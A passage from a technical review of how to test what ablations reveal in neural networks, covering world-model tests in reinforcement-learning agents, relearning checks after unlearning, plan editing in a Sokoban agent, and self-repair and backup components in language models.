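A feature can also be decodable in a form that the planner can't use. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a world model whose planner prefers actions that bring the predicted latent state closer to the goal's. On a block-pushing task, four of the versions differed by at most 0.03 in probe $R^2$ for the main quantities, but their success rates ranged from 49.3 to 92.7 percent. The latent states contained similar information but differed in how well the distances between them ranked candidate plans. Each version was trained only once,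 so chance may explain part of the range.

### Tasks that require the capability

A behavioural test avoids the question of format by giving the agent a problem it can solve only with the capability. The ordinary score rarely provides such a test. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, recommends using tasks that depend on the capability and comparing the results with those of a model that never trained on the relevant data. For a loss ablation, the closest equivalent to that model is an agent in which no loss could train the component.

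For world models, one such test is Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), introduced in *The LoCA Regret* (2020). It draws on experiments that distinguish planning from habit in rodents and humans, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explains. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, use a simpler version:

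1. The agent trains throughout an environment with two exits. The first is worth 4 points and the second 2, so from most places it should learn to head for the first.
2. The first exit's value drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around that exit, which it cannot leave without ending the episode.
3. The experimenter tests the agent throughout the environment. It should now head for the second exit, although it has had no new experience outside the zone.

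An agent can work out the new policy by combining the changed reward with what it already knows about how places connect. Success is therefore good evidence of a usable world model, but failure does not show that the agent lacks one. Wan and colleagues tested three simple agents that all learned an explicit model and did equally well in the first phase. Only one adapted, and it used its model to update the values of randomly chosen states. Another updated only the value of the state it was in. The third agent's model predicted two steps ahead and so depended on its old behaviour. An agent with no model scored higher in the second phase than the two that failed, because it kept going to the first exit and collecting 1 point.

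DreamerV2 and its predecessor PlaNet adapted poorly on LoCA, as MuZero had in earlier work. An ablated agent that fails this test may still be able to predict, especially if the full agent fails too.

The extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues is another behavioural test for agents that take goals as input, although Cifuentes notes that its estimates are less accurate if the agent chooses at random.

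Experimenters can also test the dynamics module on its own. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy heads from trained TD-MPC2 agents and planned with only the frozen dynamics module. Agents with accurate dynamics did as well as before. On two tasks learned from images, the dynamics were very inaccurate, and the reward dropped sharply. The heads had been compensating for the inaccurate dynamics, even though the dynamics module had been trained with its own loss.

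### How quickly does the capability return?

A network sometimes retains something that neither its behaviour nor a probe reveals. In a relearning test, the experimenter copies the ablated agent, restores the deleted loss and measures how quickly the capability returns. Tests of gradient routing similarly used retraining to check what deletion had removed.

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked this method on language models with a known history. Some models learned the birth cities of invented people and then underwent unlearning meant to make them forget some of these facts. In some of these models, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts had to remain there. Other models never saw the facts. To measure relearning, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. A comparison group was retrained on people the model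 had never learned about.

Kaleem scored each test by the chance that it ranked a fact from an unlearned model above one from a never-taught model, so 0.5 means no difference. For models known to retain the facts, the models' answers scored at most 0.58, probes on the last layer scored 0.81 to 0.89, and relearning scored 0.65 to 0.80. Both internal tests can therefore detect knowledge that barely shows in the answers.

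On ordinary unlearned models, however, the two tests disagreed. After unlearning with a method called RMU, a probe on the last layer scored 0.50, as if the facts were gone, but the relearning test scored 0.82. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the facts.

An agent may also relearn quickly because training on rewards gave its encoder good general features, from which any prediction would be easy to learn. An untrained network does not control for this, so a better comparison is an agent trained for just as long with all gradients into its dynamics module blocked. If the ablated agent relearns faster than that one, its module probably retained something, though a difference between the two encoders could also explain the gap. Even then, relearning speed does not show whether the agent was using what it retained.

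### Editing the plans of a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence comes from changing the information inside the network and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using an agent that had no world model and no planning objective. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Planning ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

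The agent has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might plan with two concepts, which they defined for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

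Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". Linear probes read these values from the agent's 32 numbers for a single square. They did far better than linear probes given the raw board, so the agent had computed something that a linear readout of the board did not provide.

The decoded arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a route that would not work. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

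They then tested whether the agent followed these plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. To change the plan, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

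| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

A control is necessary because the random vectors also diverted the agent onto the long route. In five of the six comparisons, they did so about 30 percent of the time on average, with large differences between vectors. The probe vectors worked much more often, and after some edits the decoded plan also switched to the new route. The clearest result for boxes is in the third layer, where the random vectors almost never worked.

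Bush and colleagues also examined checkpoints from the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could decode the two concepts, the more additional levels the agent solved when given time to think. We would expect this if the agent's planning depended on those concepts.

The experiment shows that this agent planned and that its plans guided its actions, although someone who looked only at the training code might have concluded that it could not plan. The result is weaker evidence about prediction in general, because both concepts describe what the agent itself will do. An agent could represent them without being able to predict the result of an arbitrary action. The network also stores separate numbers for each square, which suits Sokoban particularly well.

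### Are the dynamics right away from the training data?

An agent that uses its predictions may still predict well only in familiar situations. *Recovered or Memorized?* (Francisco, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 35 TD-MPC2 agents that had learned to swing up a pendulum, five in each of seven training settings. The researchers used a linear map to turn the predicted latent states into observations and compared the resulting paths with the simulator's. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no movement scores 0.

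The agents had to beat a memoriser, which looks up the most similar recorded state and repeats what followed. Over ten steps, agents with the standard settings scored 0.58 and the memoriser scored 0.28. The agents' advantage was statistically significant in six of the seven settings. Over 25 steps, agents in none of the settings reliably beat a prediction of no movement.

Next, the researchers chose states with unusually high speeds, far from anything in the agents' training data. They altered part of the latent state and compared the change in the predicted path with the change in the simulator. A model that predicts no effect from the alteration would have an error of 1. The agents' average errors ranged from 0.84 to 1.05 over five steps, from 1.29 to 1.61 over ten and from 1.73 to 2.27 over 25. Away from familiar states, the agents therefore predicted the effects of most alterations no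 better than a model that ignored them.

The linear map may have missed dynamics that the agents encoded in some other way. But these agents trained with their dynamics loss, so an ablated agent that also fails on unfamiliar states may not have lost anything the full agent had.

### Combining the results

The table below assumes that the full agent passed the same tests. If it did not, the ablation had no demonstrated capability to remove. "Decodable" means a new probe beats its controls on predicted states, including those for unusual actions. "Used" means edits change the agent's behaviour as expected more often than random edits do. A "no" in either column is only as reliable as the test is at finding the capability in the full agent.

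| Decodable? | Used? | Score changed? | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent kept the capability without the loss. The score does not show what the capability is worth. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The capability survived, perhaps in a weaker form. The change may come from that weakening or from a side effect of the ablation. |
| Yes | No | No | The information remains, but the agent can reach the same score without relying on it. |
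| Yes | No | Yes | The agent may have lost the ability to use the information, or the score may have changed for another reason. |
| No | No | No | The agent probably does not need the capability for this task, provided a relearning test also finds nothing. |
| No | No | Yes | The capability may matter. The researcher still has to rule out poor tuning, chance and other side effects. |
| No | Yes | Either | The probe missed the capability, which may be in another format or another part of the network. |

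## What does disabling parts of a finished network reveal?

To ablate part of the five-component agent at inference time, an experimenter could overwrite the dynamics module's predictions during planning and measure how far the score falls. No training follows, so the reward and value losses cannot rebuild what was removed. But the fall may still understate the module's role, because later parts of the network can compensate within the same forward pass (the single run from input to output). Most of the evidence of such compensation comes from language models.

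### What to put in the component's place

When an experimenter disables a component, later parts of the network still need an input from it, so the experimenter has to supply a value. The choice of value determines what the ablation tests. Let $A(x)$ be the component's normal output on input $x$, $M(x)$ the network's output, and $M_A(x, a)$ the network's output when the experimenter sets the component to $a$. The damage is the average loss $L$ between $M_A(x, a)$ and $M(x)$.

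| Ablation | Value that replaces $A(x)$ | What would the network do if the component... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | output nothing? |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | always gave its average output? |
| Resample | $A(X')$, for an unrelated input $X'$ | responded to some other input? |
| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$, where $\pi(x)$ is $x$ with one relevant detail changed | responded as if that detail were different? |
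| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_A(X,a), M(X))\right]$ | gave the single most helpful constant? |

Li and Janson, who introduced optimal ablation, point out that replacing a component's output can hurt a network's performance in two ways. The replacement deletes information about the current input, and it may also "spoof" the rest of the network by supplying false information or a value that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributes.

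A small example shows how the two differ. Suppose a component's output, $A$, is 9 or 11 with equal probability. In one network, the later computation passes $A$ on unchanged. In another, it computes $(A-10)^2$, which is 1 for either value. The table gives the mean squared error after each ablation.

| Later computation | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
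| $(A-10)^2$ | 9,801 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second network, zero and mean ablation both show damage even though the network uses no information from the component. Optimal ablation never gives a higher loss than zero, mean or resample ablation. Those methods choose a replacement value without regard to the current input, so their average loss is an average over constants, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. This guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement value depends on the input.

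The differences are large in practice. Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, the units that carry information from one position in a text to another. The task was indirect object identification (IOI). When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resample ablation and 11.1 percent as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the inserted zero.

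The same problem would arise in the five-component agent. An all-zero latent state may be unlike any input the reward and value heads were trained on. Their estimates could then be wrong enough to make the planner fail, even on a task that hardly needs prediction.

### A switch with two settings

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of what an ablation can test. It treats the network as a detailed causal model. A simpler model describes the network correctly, and counts as an abstraction of it, if it predicts the result of each permitted intervention.

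For an ablation, the simpler model needs only three variables: the input $X$, the output $Y$, and a switch $Z$ that is 1 if the experimenter has disabled the component. Both $X$ and $Z$ affect $Y$. When $Z$ is 0, $Y$ is the network's normal output. When $Z$ is 1, $Y$ is the degraded behaviour the experimenter predicted, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs, and everything else is unchanged. The abstraction is exact if the ablated network behaves in just this way.

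Disabling a component tests whether the network needs it, but not what its values represent. As Geiger and colleagues note, an ablation can therefore indicate whether a network uses a concept but not how. To test how, an experimenter gives the component the value it would have had on a different input and predicts the specific change in the output. The edits to the Sokoban agent's plans were a similar test. Ablation can also mislead about whether a component is used, because if another component compensates, the predicted degradation does not appear, even though the disabled component may have performed the function before the intervention.

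### Repair within a single forward pass

Compensation is easiest to measure in transformers because each layer adds its output to a running sum. The network rescales the final sum and converts it into logits, the scores for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can therefore calculate a component's direct effect, the part of a logit that comes from the component's own addition to the sum. An ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later layers.

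The total effect of removing a component should usually be larger than its direct effect, since the removal may also disrupt whatever depends on that component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones about which sport an athlete played, and replaced each layer's output with its output on other prompts.

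Two kinds of change in later layers partly made up for the loss. In some examples, a later attention layer contributed much more to the correct answer. Some late MLP layers, which process each position of the text separately, normally lower the score, or logit, of the most likely token, and they now lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that such compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables units and so rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model had trained without dropout.

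Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, repeated the test with single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is disabled, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the logit even rose.

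Part of the repair involved no other component taking over. The final rescaling divides the running sum by a number $S$ that reflects its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the sum, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, disabling the head changes the logit by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$. The 2 percent shift in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

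Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that normally lower the correct logit and lower it less once the head is disabled. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect, but which ones varied by prompt. In one test on Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

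### Counterweights already at work

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already coupled to it in the intact network, and that the ablation only changes the strength of the signal they respond to.

They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. If a core neuron has the value $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, the experimenter can set it to any point on the line

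$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}.$$

The dose, $\lambda$, sets the neuron's value. At 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the value it normally has for the other statement.

On this scale, standard ablations correspond to unexpected doses. If $a = 3$ and $a' = 1$, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. For the partner statement, setting it to zero is a dose of +2, so the ablation doubles the neuron's original signal. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average but can be far from it for individual pairs.

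Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict at different doses, and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Components with a negative slope $\gamma_r$, called counterweights, contribute more to the verdict as the core's signal weakens, while those with a positive slope, called relays, contribute less. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliably sloping line between doses of 1 and −1, and 52 of these were counterweights. A component that switched on only after serious damage would instead have a flat line until the dose reached some threshold. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

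The weights alone also partly predicted which components would respond most, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. We would expect this if the coupling existed before any ablation. The evidence that the response is exactly linear is weaker, because the two extra doses lay between the fitted ones, where any smooth curve might have predicted them well. The response levels off beyond a dose of −1. The study also covers mainly one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose which components to test based on their links to words about truth and falsity.

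### Finding backups by removing the primary circuit

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from the opposite picture, in which a backup does little until the main component fails. Ablating such a backup in the intact network has no effect, so it looks just like an irrelevant component. Their method removes the known primary components $S$ first, and then scores each remaining component $u$ by how much its own ablation effect has grown:

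$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how far the ablation moves the model's output probabilities. An irrelevant component scores zero because it has no effect either time. A component that is equally important in both conditions also scores zero.

Earlier work on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small had identified three "name mover" heads that supply the correct name, and eight backups. In a later test, removing the three name movers reduced the margin between the correct and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

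The score ranked a documented backup head above another head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that examined only the intact network. Using only the effects measured after the removal, without subtracting those measured before it, gave 75.8 percent. Gong and colleagues also tried removing other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage. The score's accuracy then fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than guessing, so the backups respond to the loss of the original three heads and not to damage in general.

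To test whether the response mattered, they removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that these heads couldn't compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when eight random heads were frozen instead, though the random result varied widely. The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the score agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

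### Do the two accounts conflict?

In both studies, the response grows with the size of the disturbance, and rescaling explains little of it. Freezing the rescaling made Gong and colleagues' method more accurate, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked to rescaling. That share is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, possibly because deleting a head shrinks the running sum, while exchanging a neuron's value may not.

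Researchers disagree over whether backup heads are dormant. Ahmad and colleagues examined the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit and found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Five of the seven were documented backups. A head that suppresses the name the model is about to predict had by far the steepest slope.

But a negative slope means only that a head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal falls. The head could be opposing the correct name less or supporting it more. Together, the eight backups already supported the correct name in the intact network, with a combined direct contribution of 0.57. The same head can therefore be a "counterweight" in one study and a "backup" in the other. The straight lines are evidence against a sudden switch, but they do not show that every repairing component had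 opposed the original.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, disabled the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the correct name. The rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from suppression heads suppressing less, 0.51 from increased support by all other components, and most of the remainder from rescaling.

The amount recovered also changed with model size. In models from the Pythia family, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered all of that contribution, while the one with 12 billion recovered only about 0.12 logits. An experimenter who looked only at the drop in output might conclude that the heads in the smaller model did nothing, although they had contributed as much as those in the larger one.

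### Checks on an ablated head

Before considering compensation, an experimenter must check that the ablation disabled the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an easy mistake in existing code. An attention layer computes each head's output separately, then mixes the outputs with a matrix. The code zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the mixing, so it did not isolate the intended head.

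With two heads, the mixing might produce $o_1 = h_1 + h_2$ and $o_2 = h_1 - h_2$. Setting $o_1$ to zero removes part of both heads' contributions and leaves $h_1$ in $o_2$. To disable the first head, the experimenter has to set $h_1$ to zero before the mixing. On a task that required GPT-2 small to complete a repeated list of words, setting outputs to zero before the mixing and after it gave almost unrelated results for the 144 heads (correlation 0.057). The two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

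The choice of score can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. Its accuracy on the copying task was 99.5 percent, but a head could still have a large effect on the model's confidence without changing which word it ranked first. Huang measured every head's effect using the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

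Some heads will look important by chance, and many heads do at least a little damage when disabled. Huang therefore chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Disabling one of them lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. For 1,000 random sets of five heads the average was 0.029, and for sets drawn from the same layers it was 0.051. None of the 2,000 control sets had as large an average effect as the chosen heads.

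This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter for the copying task, but not that copying is their particular function. Ablating them also made the correct arithmetic answers less likely. The effect on copying exceeded the effect on arithmetic by 0.139, and about 8 percent of random sets of heads matched that difference. In a larger run, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27 percent of random sets matched it. An experimenter who disables an agent's dynamics module likewise needs to compare the results with those from disabling other modules of similar size, and to include tasks that should not require prediction.

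### Losing a part and never having had it

These experiments all keep the weights fixed, so the rest of the network can compensate only in ways its training already made possible. A network that trains without a component or a loss can adapt far more.

Moon and Brenner (2026), in *Does a Prosody-Trained Representation Help Beyond Trainable Fusion?*, compared the two situations in one speech recogniser. Its small trainable modules combine features from a large pretrained speech model, whose weights stay frozen, with a second input that describes prosody, such as the pitch and loudness of the voice. Moon and Brenner trained one version with the prosody input and another with zeros in its place, then changed the first version's prosody input without retraining. The table gives differences in word error rate, in percentage points, on three collections of recorded speech.

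| Collection | Trained with prosody, compared with trained on zeros | Trained with prosody, then given zeros | Trained with prosody, then given another recording's prosody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckeye | +0.07 | +4.85 | +0.42 |
| Switchboard | −0.09 | +16.93 | +1.06 |
| AMI | 0.00 | +12.77 | +1.01 |

Replacing the prosody input with zeros at inference would suggest that the input is vital, while retraining without it would suggest that it is useless. These results are compatible because the finished recogniser relies on the input to some extent, but one trained without it learns to do equally well. This is probably because the pretrained features already contain much of the same information.

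The zeros also exaggerate how much the finished recogniser relies on prosody, because it never received an all-zero input during training. Moon and Brenner treat this test only as a sanity check. Prosody from another recording, which is closer to the recogniser's training inputs, did less than a tenth as much damage. Even with zeros as their second input, the small modules lowered the error rate by 0.71 to 1.45 points compared with a recogniser that lacked them. A researcher who had compared only the full version with that simpler one would have credited prosody with an improvement that came from the extra trainable parts.

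Geneticists have found a similar contrast. A knockout permanently disables a gene, so the animal develops without it, whereas a knockdown temporarily reduces the gene's product. In 2015, Andrea Rossi and colleagues reported that knocking down the gene *egfl7* in zebrafish embryos caused severe blood vessel defects, while most fish with a disabling mutation in it developed normally. Unlike the knockdown fish, the mutants produced more of certain related proteins. A knockdown can also do harm through unintended effects, as inserting a zero into a network can, so the researchers gave the same treatment to the mutants, which were less sensitive to it than normal fish. The parallel with neural networks is loose because the fish compensate by changing the activity of existing genes, not by training on an objective.

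### Which part performs the function?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for an output belongs to the layer that produces it in the intact network or to the parts that would replace that layer. In a standard philosophical example of this problem, two people throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it. The first throw caused the breaking, even though the second stone was right behind and would have broken the bottle anyway. This is preemption, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as examples of it. If both stones hit together, the breaking is overdetermined. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that the term usually covers causes that are not necessary for their effects. In both situations, a test that removes one cause and looks for a difference in the outcome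 will miss that cause.

Counterweights fit the example less well, because they do not take over when another part fails. Suppose a part P adds 1 to the correct answer's score. In one network, a backup adds nothing until P fails and then adds 0.8. In another, a counterweight subtracts 0.8 while P is active and nothing otherwise.

| Measurement | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the intact network | 1 | 0.2 |
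| Drop when P is disabled and the other part can respond | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drop when P is disabled and the other part is frozen | 1 | 1 |
| Change when only the other part is disabled | 0 | +0.8 |

Disabling P gives the same results in both networks, with or without freezing. The small drop understates what P does in the network with a backup, where P normally produces the whole score, but it accurately measures what P adds after the cancellation in the network with a counterweight. Disabling only the other part distinguishes the two cases, at least if the backup is completely dormant.

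We can therefore reasonably say that a part performs a function if its activity produces the effect in the intact network, even if another part would take over when it is disabled. Whether the finished network needs that part is a separate question, and the result may be different again for a network trained without it, as it was for the speech recogniser. Gradient routing is meant to make these answers agree by confining a capability to one region during training, so that no backup develops elsewhere.
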